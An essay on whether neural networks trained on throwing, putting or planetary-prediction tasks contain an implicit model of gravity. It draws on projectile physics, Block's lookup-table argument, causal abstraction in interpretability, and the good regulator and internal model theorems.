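# Whether a model trained on a physics task contains an implicit model of gravity and dynamics

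## The question and the physics it needs

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Engineers have trained such networks to throw objects into boxes, putt golf balls and predict the paths of planets, often without giving them any physics equations. Gravity still shapes every example, and researchers disagree about what a network that does the task well has learned from this. It may have learned a world model, which is something inside the system that represents the states of its surroundings, how those states change, or both. Such a model would be implicit, because nobody built it in and the network does not output it, so researchers can only infer it from what the network does or from the numbers it computes along the way.

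### The target-hitting argument

Take a launcher on level ground that fires a ball at 20 metres per second. A network receives one number, the distance to a target, and returns one number, the angle at which the launcher should point. After training, it almost always hits. A natural argument then runs:

1. The network hits targets reliably, at many distances.
2. Where the ball lands depends on gravity and on the launch conditions (speed, angle, height of release).
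3. A system whose choices did not reflect that dependence would miss, except by luck.
4. So the network must hold something that does the work of the law of motion.

The first three claims are hard to fault. They establish that the network's behaviour depends on the law, because training under weaker gravity would have produced a network that picks other angles. But it doesn't follow that the network contains the law. Gravity also shapes a river bed, and nobody credits the river bed with a model of gravity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give an example closer to computing in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

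Some theorists have offered proofs that certain kinds of success at a task require an internal model. Most of the evidence, though, comes from examining particular networks, so it helps to know what a network contains.

### How a network learns to throw

In *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Turcato, Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a network very like the one in the argument. Their simulated robot arm throws a golf ball into a cylinder 5 centimetres in radius. The arm always releases the ball at the same angle to the ground, so the network takes in the target's three coordinates and outputs only the speed.

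One version of the network has two rows of 200 units between input and output. Each unit in the first row multiplies the three coordinates by its own three numbers, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. The second row does the same with the first row's 200 results, and a final unit turns the second row's results into a speed. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, about 41,000 of them here, and they are fixed once training ends. The activations are the 400 results that the two rows compute for a particular target, so they change with each new target. If the network has a model of how balls fly, that model is somewhere in the weights, and the activations should show traces of it.

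To get examples, the team had the simulated arm throw the ball in random directions at random speeds and recorded where it landed. They then treated each landing point as the target, which made the speed of that throw the right answer for that target. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average squared difference between the network's answers and the right ones. After many rounds, the network throws fairly well. The training procedure does not include the strength of gravity, which affects the network only through the landing points.

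The same method works on real machines. *AIMY* (2022) describes a table tennis ball launcher whose network turns a desired ball position into two launch angles and a wheel speed. The network learned from 66,581 examples drawn from 415 recorded flights, because every ball position measured before the bounce can serve as a target.

Hitting a target reliably is harder than the argument's first premise suggests. The network that Turcato and colleagues trained improved with more throws but never became perfect. In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) compared versions of a robot that picks objects out of a bin and tosses them into boxes. One version learned its throwing speeds from scratch, and in simulation it landed 70.9% of balls after 15,000 training steps. A second used the textbook formula for the speed and learned only how to grasp, and it landed 98.6%. The full system computed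 the speed from the formula, added a correction learned by a network, and landed 99.6%. Someone who watched only the full system might infer that it had learned a model of gravity, although its designers had built the formula in.

### The formulas for a thrown ball

Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration as the force on it divided by its mass, a = F/m. Near the ground, the force of gravity on a body is its mass times a constant g, so the mass cancels and everything falls with the same acceleration, g = 9.8 metres per second squared. OpenStax's *Projectile Motion*, a chapter in a free university textbook, derives a projectile's path by treating its horizontal and vertical motion separately.

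A ball that leaves at speed v and angle θ starts with upward speed v sin(θ) and loses g of it every second. Its height after t seconds is v sin(θ) t − ½gt², which returns to zero at the flight time

T = 2v sin(θ) / g.

Meanwhile it moves sideways at an unchanging v cos(θ). Multiplying that by T gives the range

R = v² sin(2θ) / g.

Both formulas assume level ground and no air resistance. At 20 metres per second, the launcher has a maximum range of 40.8 metres, reached at an angle of 45°. It can hit a target at 30 metres with either a low shot at 23.7°, which takes 1.6 seconds, or a high one at 66.3°, which takes 3.7 seconds.

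The pair of solutions can wreck the training. If the examples contain flat shots and lobs in equal numbers, the answer with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two angles, 45°, and the ball flies almost 11 metres past the target. Zeng and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by fixing the release at 45°, which leaves the speed as the only unknown. Suppose the launcher's examples likewise contain only flat shots. What the network has to learn is then a single curve:

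θ = ½ arcsin(gR / v²).

Gravity and launch speed enter this curve only through the ratio g/v². Every training shot used the same g and v, so the network cannot learn either value from the data. A launcher on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, would produce the same curve if it fired at 8.2 metres per second.

The curve is also very easy to imitate. Artillery crews worked for centuries from printed range tables, which listed the elevation needed to reach each distance. For the launcher, a table with six entries, one for every 5 metres from 10 to 35, would put every shot within 20 centimetres of its target if straight lines were drawn between neighbouring entries. On the Moon, with the same table and launch speed, a shot meant for 30 metres would land at 180.

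A defender of the argument can reply that the table does do the work of the law between 10 and 35 metres on Earth, and that the conclusion is meant to cover nothing more. That is fair, but then the conclusion means little more than that the network hits its target. To be interesting, it needs a stronger sense of "does the work of the law". There are several, up to the network being able to state the law and reason with it.

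### Acting and predicting

Choosing a launch angle is a control task, in which the system must act to achieve a goal. It learns a policy, which maps its observations and goal to an action. In a prediction task, the system only has to output a body's future position.

*Autonomous Golf Putting with Data-Driven and Physics-Based Methods* (2022) describes both approaches in a putting robot. The team first tried a network that predicts how a stroke will move the ball, along with a separate search that tries strokes until the predicted result is good. They also trained a network that chooses the stroke directly from the situation on the green, and they ended up using only that one.

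The predicting network has to be accurate for bad strokes as well as good ones, because the search uses its predictions for both. The stroke-choosing network only has to produce good strokes, so it can represent less. The launcher network likewise doesn't need to represent anything about the flight. However accurate its aim, it can't output the ball's position one second after the 23.7° shot (18.3 metres out and 3.1 metres up), whereas a network trained to predict that position could. Other things being equal, then, good prediction across many situations is better evidence than good aim for a model of dynamics (the rule by which the state of a system changes over time), though it is still some way from proof.

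Some control systems contain a model of dynamics because their designers built one in. The main method that Turcato and colleagues propose first fits a statistical model of how the thrown object moves from one instant to the next. It then simulates throws with that model and adjusts the policy until the simulated throws land where they should. The method reached almost 100% accuracy in simulation. Its model of flight is explicit, so the question of an implicit model arises for the plain network, which the team trained on the same task without such a model.

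Feedback also makes a policy's accuracy harder to interpret. In *Learning to Throw* (2026), a policy flies a small four-rotor drone that swings a payload on a cable and releases it toward targets 1.5 to 2.5 metres away. The policy continually observes the drone and the payload and adjusts. On the real drone, its landing errors were about 3.6 centimetres larger than in simulation at all three targets, including one outside its training range. This is impressive, but a policy that can correct itself until release has less to work out in advance than one that commits to an angle at the start. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that it predicts the whole throw.

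### Gravity beyond the ground

The constant g is a local approximation. Newton's law of gravitation says that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant of nature. Setting this force equal to mg for a body at the Earth's surface gives g = GM/r², with M the mass of the Earth, as OpenStax's *Key Equations* lists it. A ball that rises 10 metres changes its distance from the Earth's centre by less than two parts in a million, so a thrower can treat g as fixed. A faster projectile cannot be handled this way. At about 8,000 metres per second the ground curves away as quickly as the projectile falls, and it goes into orbit. The thrown ball and the planet obey the same law, though a network that has only seen thrown balls has no examples from which to learn how gravity weakens with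 distance.

People predicted the motions of the planets long before Newton published his law of gravity. Johannes Kepler studied another astronomer's records for some 20 years and arrived at three rules that describe these motions without using the concept of force. OpenStax's *Satellites and Kepler's Laws* sets them out: each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of a planet's orbital period P is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the Sun.

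Newton's law explains why they hold. For a circular orbit, gravity must supply exactly the force that keeps the planet turning, so GMm/r² = mv²/r, where M is now the mass of the Sun and m that of the planet. The planet's mass cancels. Its speed is the length of the circle divided by the time, 2πr/P, and putting that in gives

P² = 4π²r³ / GM.

This is Kepler's third law with the constant filled in, and the constant contains the mass of the Sun. Kepler's version can compare two planets orbiting the same star, while Newton's can also be used for a different star. If the star had twice the Sun's mass, a planet at the same distance would have a year shorter by a factor of about 1.4.

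In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on this history. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current AI models, to predict the next position in ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every path in the data was a Kepler ellipse. A system that could continue such ellipses without representing force or mass could in principle have scored just as well. The score alone therefore cannot show whether the network learned Newton's law of gravitation, and the network did badly when the team adapted it to new tasks that depend on that law.

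### Why it matters what the network has learned

The question matters in practice because conditions change. Li and colleagues say the crucial question behind many disputes over world models is whether high performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test. A network that has the six-entry table and one that has the range formula throw almost equally well until the launch speed changes. The network with the formula then needs one new number, while the other needs a new table.

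Having the right law doesn't guarantee accurate throws either. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the version that used the formula for throwing without a learned correction landed 82.6% of objects of the kinds it had trained on and 50.0% of new kinds. The formula treats every object as a point that leaves the gripper at the gripper's speed, which is wrong for a hammer held by the end of its handle.

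The other reason is that people who use a network mostly see its performance, and they want to know what they can infer from it about how the network works. According to *Physical AI* (2026), what a world model keeps depends on its task. A representation good enough to decide whether a drawer opens can leave out the drawer's texture but must keep track of the latch. For the launcher, this means that success at hitting targets is evidence for whatever hitting those targets required. The task used one speed, level ground and one gravity, so it required a single smooth curve.

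## What "functionally equivalent to a law" could mean

A system is functionally equivalent to a law if it does the same job as the law. But the job might be a few throws on one field, or it might be everything a physicist does with Newton's equations. Most of what people could mean by the phrase falls into five grades:

1. *Match on the trained range.* The system's outputs agree with the law on cases like those in its training.
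2. *Match across the law's range.* The outputs agree wherever the law holds, including under conditions that never occurred in training.
3. *Same states.* The system treats two situations as alike exactly when the law does, and it keeps doing so when it learns a new task. (A state is the set of quantities that together fix what happens next, such as position and velocity.)
4. *Same causal structure.* Quantities inside the system correspond to quantities in the law, and changing one of them changes the output in the way the law requires.
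5. *Explicit statement.* The system can state the law and reason with it.

The numbering suggests a ladder, but a system can skip rungs. A physics student who can derive the range formula may still throw badly.

### Five launchers and one target

In the earlier example, with a launch speed of 20 metres per second and a target 30 metres away, the low shot on Earth (g = 9.81) requires an angle of 23.7°. Five launchers that work differently inside can all output this angle, but on the Moon, where g = 1.62, they do not all give the same angle.

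| Launcher | How it finds the angle | Where the ball lands on the Moon | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range table | Six stored angles, with straight lines between them | 182 m | Match on the trained range |
| Fitted curve | A polynomial in the distance | 182 m | Match on the trained range |
| Large table | A stored angle for every combination of distance, speed and gravity | 30 m | Match across the law's range |
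| Coded table | Converts the situation to a serial number, then looks up the angle | 30 m | Same states |
| Solver | Computes gR/v², then the angle | 30 m | Same causal structure |

The range table and the fitted curve take only the distance as input, so they output 23.7° on the Moon too, where the right angle is 3.5°. The other three hit the target because g is one of their inputs, perhaps from a sensor that times a falling weight.

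A model that wrongly predicts where a ball lands on the Moon may still contain most of the law. A solver with gravitational acceleration hard-coded as 9.81 would also predict 182 metres, even though it has the rest of the law and needs only that one number replaced.

The large table and the coded table both always give the right angle, so only a new task can distinguish them. Suppose that distances are sometimes given in feet. The large table stores 30 metres and 98.4 feet as separate entries that happen to contain the same angle, while the coded table first converts both to the same serial number. An engineer then adds flight times to both tables, using only examples in metres. The large table will return nothing for 98.4 feet, but the coded table will return the right flight time because it treats the two descriptions as one state.

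Still, no part of serial number 48,213 represents gravity. Adding one to it might give a throw on Mars at a different speed. In the solver, the engineer can overwrite g with 1.62 halfway through a computation, and the output changes from 23.7° to 3.5°. The solver outputs only angles, which is the only reason it doesn't count as stating the law explicitly.

### What hits on still targets leave open

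Even the solver could work without a separate value for g if its targets never moved, because the range depends on gravity and launch speed only through the ratio g/v². For example, doubling gravity and multiplying the launch speed by √2 leaves every range unchanged.

With the stronger gravity and faster launch, the flight time, 2v sin(θ)/g, falls by a factor of √2, from 1.64 seconds to 1.16 seconds for the shot at 23.7°. This matters if the target moves. Suppose the target starts at 30 metres and rolls away at 2 metres per second. The right angle for the low shot is then 28.0° under the original conditions and 26.5° under the new ones. A launcher that kept using 28.0° would overshoot by about 1.1 metres. Hits on moving targets therefore determine v/g as well as g/v², and the two ratios together determine both g and v.

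Equivalence to a law is therefore relative to a set of tasks. For still targets, a launcher that holds only the ratio g/v² lacks nothing, because the task depends on g only through that ratio. For moving targets, the launcher also needs the flight time, which the ratio alone doesn't determine.

A model can also be functionally equivalent to a law while storing different variables from those in the law's usual form. A launcher for moving targets could store its maximum range, v²/g (40.8 metres), and the time a ball fired straight up takes to reach its highest point, v/g (2.04 seconds). These two numbers are enough to hit everything the solver hits. Neither is g, but dividing the first by the square of the second gives 9.81. A researcher who searched this launcher for a number that varies only with gravity would not find one, but it would be wrong to conclude that the launcher does not account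 for gravity.

### Block's machine

Michael Dummett held in 1976 that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to a language speaker would have as much right as a person to be credited with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Applied to throwing, his view requires only that a network's behavior match the law across the law's range, whatever mechanism produces it.

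The best-known counterexample to such views comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It describes a machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden machine and a hidden person. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. In Block's thought experiment, a team writes down all of those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It repeats this with the conversation so far each time the judge replies. Its answers are always sensible, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

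Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block excludes only certain kinds of processing, and would count Martians with a very different psychology from ours as intelligent. Applied to throwing, the argument implies that even matching the law across its range is not enough, but it leaves open which of the higher grades would be. Block admits to having no account of the "richness" that the machine lacks.

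Block argues that the memorising machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence, even if nobody could build it. He estimates that an hour's conversation allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Some critics still defend behavioural criteria for intelligence. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), announces a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, settles its lack of intelligence.

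Block's reply works against a definition, but size matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual network. The range table needs six entries because only distance varies. If six values per quantity are enough, a table for six quantities (say distance, target height, launch speed, gravity, wind and target speed) has 46,656 entries, already more than the roughly 41,000 weights in the throwing network that Turcato and colleagues trained. A table for ten quantities has about 60 million. Accurate aim at different distances is therefore hardly any evidence against a table, but accuracy under ten conditions that vary independently is strong evidence against one. It is weaker evidence for the equations, because a patchwork of rough rules can also be compact.

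Block would point out that anyone who appeals to the size of the lookup table has already set a condition on what happens inside the system. That seems right, so the argument is now about internal processing.

### One cause behind many throws

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers should describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and how physical parts carry out those steps. At the first level, all five launchers do the same thing on Earth, and projectile physics explains why 23.7° is the right answer for each. They differ at the second level. "The launcher computes the range formula" is therefore true of the range table at the first level but false at the second, which may explain some of the disagreement about implicit models.

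Marr's scheme doesn't specify what a system would need at the middle level to have the law. Two philosophers of language, Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, worked out a criterion for a similar problem. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another gives a meaning for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's correct understanding of all 100 cannot show which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

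Evans answered that a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if a single internal state causes the speaker to understand all ten sentences containing a given name. If so, damage to that state should make the speaker stop understanding all ten together, and someone who learns a new name from a few sentences should understand the others without further teaching. Davies added that if the speaker changes their mind about what a word means, their understanding of every sentence with that word should change at once.

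The same test works for throwing. Suppose a launcher is moved from Earth to the Moon, aims at 30 metres, and is shown that the ball landed at 182. If one internal quantity determines its aim at all distances, this throw is enough to correct it, because the launch angle θ and the range R give the new value of g/v² = sin(2θ)/R, which has fallen from 0.0245 to 0.0040. The launcher should then hit targets at 60 and 200 metres without more practice. A launcher that uses the range table would learn only about the one distance. Evans and Davies ask for essentially the same causal structure, and they don't require the system to be able to put the law into words.

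Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, presents Davies's idea as a middle way between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. Conformity is a weak condition. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". A picture of a dog with slitted pupils could separate the two rules, much as a moving target separates g from v, but the result would describe only the network's behaviour, not its cause.

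Davies argued that neural networks do not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding thinks that language models can, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. One change affected several different answers, which is the pattern that Evans and Davies looked for. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it remains controversial to use the word "knowledge" for a system that may lack the concepts to express what it knows. An implicit model of gravity requires only that the answers have a common cause, whether or not that counts as knowledge.

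### The objection that anything computes everything

There is an old objection to saying that internal causes "correspond" to the quantities in a law. While the solver works out an angle, it passes through a series of states, and so does a rock next to it as it warms in the sun. We can pair the rock's first state with the solver's first, and so on through the series. Under this pairing, the rock also solves the range equation. If such a correspondence were enough, every sufficiently complex object would carry out every computation, and it would mean nothing to say that a network has the law inside it.

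The standard reply is that the pairing covers only what actually happened. Had the target been at 25 metres, the solver would have gone through different states, and the rock would have warmed in just the same way. David Chalmers therefore required that a system divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state this kind of requirement precisely. Let L be the network and H the solver. A map τ translates the network's internal values into values of the solver's variables, and a second map ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the solver. The solver correctly describes the network if, for every intervention in a chosen set,

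τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the solver and running it. For the launcher, a researcher could run the network with the Moon's gravity, copy the activations that supposedly carry g, and insert them into a run with Earth's gravity and the target at 30 metres. The output should then be 3.5°.

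A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the translation matters. A circuit takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two checks agree. A neural network does the same job, and two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Neither unit alone settles whether x₁ and x₂ match, but the two units have equal values exactly when the inputs match. A designer chose this network's weights by hand. For a network trained on the same kind of task, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it implements the circuit, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

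Researchers therefore have to search for the translation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that how people use a network determines what its inputs and outputs stand for, but only experiments can show what its intermediate values stand for. More than one translation may be correct, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between two given models is not unique. Researchers also disagree about which translations to allow. *Parasite Features* (2026) compares a strict definition, which requires a particular set of neurons to play the role of each variable, with looser ones that let the network hold the variable in some hidden code.

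Under the looser definitions, even a rock could again count as implementing the law, because a sufficiently flexible translation can do the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, without limits on the translation, an alignment between a network and an algorithm always exists. Its experiments find such alignments as the translations become more complex, even for networks that cannot do the task.

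So the translation has to be simple, but it isn't obvious how simple. If researchers accept only linear translations, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations, they will miss g in the launcher that stores 40.8 metres and 2.04 seconds, because g is a quotient of those numbers and not a sum. Geiger and colleagues suggest tying such questions to generalisation and prediction, which seems the most promising solution. Researchers could fit the translation on runs from the Earth and the Moon, freeze it, and then use it to insert the gravity of Mars, 3.71 m/s². If the launcher now outputs 8.1° for a target at 30 metres, the translation has probably found something that was already in the network, since there would be no reason to expect a translation that had only absorbed the answers for the Earth and the Moon to work on Mars.

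### Understanding and representation in deep networks

Two philosophical papers from 2026 apply these ideas to deep learning and set very different standards. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately minimal notion of understanding. A system understands a property of a target if it meets three conditions. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the target and track the property without memorising it. Fixed "bridge principles", such as sensors and rules for interpreting the output, must connect the model to the target. The system must also be able to derive predictions from the model.

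Freeborn makes "without memorising" more exact by measuring how much description a rule saves. If L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) the length of the rule and L(D | H) the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained, then the rule captures a real pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A list of throws grows with every throw, while the range formula stays the same length, so the formula compresses the data. But a rule that compresses the data can still depend on accidents of the sample, so Freeborn adds a robustness test, which requires predictions to stay about the same when features irrelevant to the property change.

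These conditions are easy to meet. The range table stays at six entries however many throws it summarises, and repainting the target doesn't affect it, so it presumably counts as understanding range a little. Freeborn would probably accept this, since understanding comes in degrees on his account. He credits the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could predict the planets' positions by interpolating between his observations, with a very limited understanding of them. Kepler understood more, and Newton more still.

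Freeborn counts a bridge principle as part of the system only if it is in place from the start and runs automatically. On the Moon, the right angle for any distance is the Earth angle for 0.165 times that distance, so an operator who knows this factor can use the Earth table to hit targets between 61 and 212 metres away. Freeborn's condition excludes these hits from the table's successes, because the operator supplies the knowledge of how range depends on gravity.

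Freeborn tested the difference between fitting and modelling on Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of the system learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. In the other version, the designer built in an elliptical orbit around the Sun, and training only fitted its parameters. Training gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. As Freeborn concedes, how much of this success came from learning is debatable, since the designer had supplied Kepler's main idea.

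A network can also move from stored answers to a rule without such help. Freeborn trained a transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, showing it 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right while failing on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to near perfection, and its scores for possible answers had the regular structure expected if they depended on the sum. The training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier work found that without this penalty such networks keep memorising indefinitely.

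Freeborn doubts that this is the usual outcome. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep networks typically learn real regularities as a patchwork, with different rules for different regions and no small set of principles behind them. Flexible networks can represent such patchworks, and training by small improvements tends to find them first. Once the error is low, further training does little to replace them with anything more unified. Human skill may often be similar. A physicist catching a ball relies on a tacit model that works for a somewhat faster throw but would probably fail on the Moon, and Freeborn still calls this understanding.

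Freeborn's standard therefore requires more than correct outputs but less than a match across the law's range. It comes closest to a partial version of "same states", in which the system only has to make the distinctions that matter for one property within some domain. The paper mentions a causal kind of understanding, which would correspond to "same causal structure", but doesn't develop it.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, requires much more. For Kieval, a scientific representation is something people can reason about to learn about the world. A physicist can point to g in the range formula, say what it stands for, and work out what would follow if it were smaller. Users of a generic deep network normally just read off its prediction. Emily Sullivan has argued that such networks still represent their targets, much as highly idealised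 toy models do. Kieval objects that users of deep networks don't match parts of the model to parts of the world, as scientists who use toy models do.

For Kieval, even a successful intervention on a network's activations would not be enough. It would show that the network uses a certain quantity, which helps explain the network, but it might not help people reason about falling bodies. Kieval's requirement is closest to the grade of explicit statement, although it concerns the people who use the network rather than the statements the network can produce.

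Kieval does see a way for a network to qualify. Designers can build theory into its architecture, as with AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose design pushes its estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality. This gives scientists some reason to trust that what the network learns follows the structure of its target, even if they cannot interpret what it learns. However, building in more of the law, as in Freeborn's elliptical model of Mars, leaves less of it for the network to find on its own, which makes this approach less useful for showing that a network has learned an implicit model.

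### What the target-hitting argument needs

The argument's conclusion is that a network which reliably hits its targets must contain something functionally equivalent to the law. Its premises establish that the network matches the law over the range it was trained on, but the range table also matches the law there. If the conclusion is meant to predict how the network will perform outside that range, the match must extend across the whole range where the law holds, or at least much of it.

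Dummett could do without the word "hold", since on his view the right behaviour is enough. But a defender who means it literally needs the network to have the same causal structure as the law, though only relative to the task and up to a change of variables. For still targets on level ground, this means one internal quantity that corresponds to g/v² under some simple translation and affects the aim at every distance. The network doesn't need a separate g, a concept of force or the ability to state a formula. If it trained under a single gravity and launch speed, the quantity would have to be somewhere in its weights, because nothing in its activations would vary with it.

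This is a modest claim, but success at the task doesn't establish it, because the fitted curve can be just as successful. Establishing it requires either a proof that any system that succeeds at sufficiently varied tasks must contain such a quantity, or evidence from the particular network.

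## Theorems on whether success requires a model

Since at least 1970, researchers have looked for a proof that success at a task requires a model. Such a proof would settle the question for every system of a certain kind without anyone having to look inside them. The theorems they have found use widely different definitions of success and of a model. Roughly, the more an agent must be able to do, the more of a model its success implies.

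### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. For the launcher, the system's state is the distance to the target, the regulator's response is the launch angle, and the outcome is how far the ball lands from the target.

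Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome occurs every time, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. Suppose the launcher sometimes fires at 23.7° and sometimes at 25° for the same distance, and the two angles produce different misses. If it always used the angle whose miss is more common overall, its outcomes would be less varied. A regulator that minimizes entropy therefore never alternates between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still alternate between the low shot and the high shot, which both hit, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity. The simplest such regulator has exactly one response to each state.

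The proof shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. By this standard, the range table with six entries is a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that makes the same response in every state would also count. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof gives the regulator the true state as its input, so a device that copies its input to its output would qualify too.

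Low entropy isn't the same as good performance either. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a regulator that could fight the garbage on a city's streets with mixed results, but instead does nothing, so the streets are always full of it. Another replies that "good" only meant good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes a launcher that overshoots every target by exactly five metres a perfect regulator. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the theorem to noisy outcomes, such as throws in gusty wind. This removes an assumption about the system but doesn't fix the problem with the word "model".

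Wentworth's repair changes the set-up so that the regulator has to store information. The regulator first receives information X and stores a summary M of it. It later receives information Y, which determines its task, and responds using only M and Y. Wentworth assumes that the responses are optimal, that M contains as little information as possible, and that the tasks vary enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state S, some Y makes the best responses differ. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the probability distribution P(S | X).

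The proof compares two values of X. If they imply the same distribution, they have the same best response on every task, so it would be wasteful for M to distinguish them. If they imply different distributions, some task requires a different response to each, so a regulator that stored the same M for both would get one of them wrong on that task.

Suppose a launcher makes a few test throws on a planet with unknown gravity g, without knowing its launch speed v, and is then told which target to hit. If all the targets stand still, the tasks are not rich enough to require M to contain more than the ratio g/v². If some targets move, M must contain both g and v, in some encoding.

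This is a real result about models, but it depends heavily on the assumption of minimal memory. A regulator with extra memory could instead store the raw record of its test throws. Trained networks are neither optimal nor minimal, and the plain launcher network makes no test throws. A summary in the comments on Wentworth's post suggests treating the training data as X and the weights as M. On that reading, the launcher network needs to store only its single curve.

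### Controllers that cancel a disturbance

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version, for linear control, of the requirement that Conant and Ashby asserted.

Suppose a 1-kilogram drone has to hover at a set height. Its controller measures how far the drone is below that height and produces 20 newtons of thrust for every metre, plus some damping. Gravity pulls the drone down with 9.81 newtons, so it settles 49 centimetres too low, where the thrust balances its weight. The usual remedy is an integrator, which adds up the error over time and contributes thrust in proportion to the total. The total grows while the drone is too low and stops growing only when the error is zero. By then the integrator supplies exactly 9.81 newtons, or 1.62 newtons on the Moon.

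The controller must contain something like an integrator, because it has to go on producing 9.81 newtons once the drone hovers at the right height and the controller's input is zero. A constant force w obeys the equation dw/dt = 0, and so does an integrator with no input. If the disturbance were a regular oscillation, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency. Francis and Wonham proved that, for linear systems in general, a feedback controller that completely removes the error for every disturbance of a given class must contain a copy of the equations that generate those disturbances.

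The proof also requires the controller to keep working when the machine's properties change slightly. Without that condition, an engineer could fix the thrust at 9.81 newtons. An extra 50 grams of payload would then leave the drone permanently about 2.5 centimetres too low.

The integrator holds a quantity that corresponds to gravity's pull on the drone, and changing that quantity changes the thrust. This is more than the good regulator theorem provides. But the integrator would hold the same quantity if a steady downdraught supplied part of the force. It models a constant force of unknown size, with no information about where the force comes from or how it would affect a thrown ball. The principle also applies only where the error has to be zero. A controller with no integrator would leave the drone just 5 millimetres low if it produced 2,000 newtons of thrust per metre of error. The principle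 also requires feedback, so it doesn't apply to a launcher that sets an angle and can't correct the flight.

### Brooks and the Watt governor

Many roboticists and philosophers doubted that skilled behaviour needs an internal model. Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can react to them directly, without storing a description that may be out of date.

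In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the best-known example of this position, the governor James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, calculates the difference from the desired speed and works out a valve setting. Watt's governor has no such steps. The arm angle and the engine speed influence each other continuously, and van Gelder thought that differential equations describe this better than talk of representations does.

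The governor depends on gravity, too. When the spindle turns at speed ω, arms of length l settle at an angle φ from the vertical, where cos φ = g/(lω²). On the Moon, the arms would reach any given angle at 41% of the speed they need on Earth. So the governor uses gravity without containing anything that represents it, and it would regulate to the wrong speed if gravity changed.

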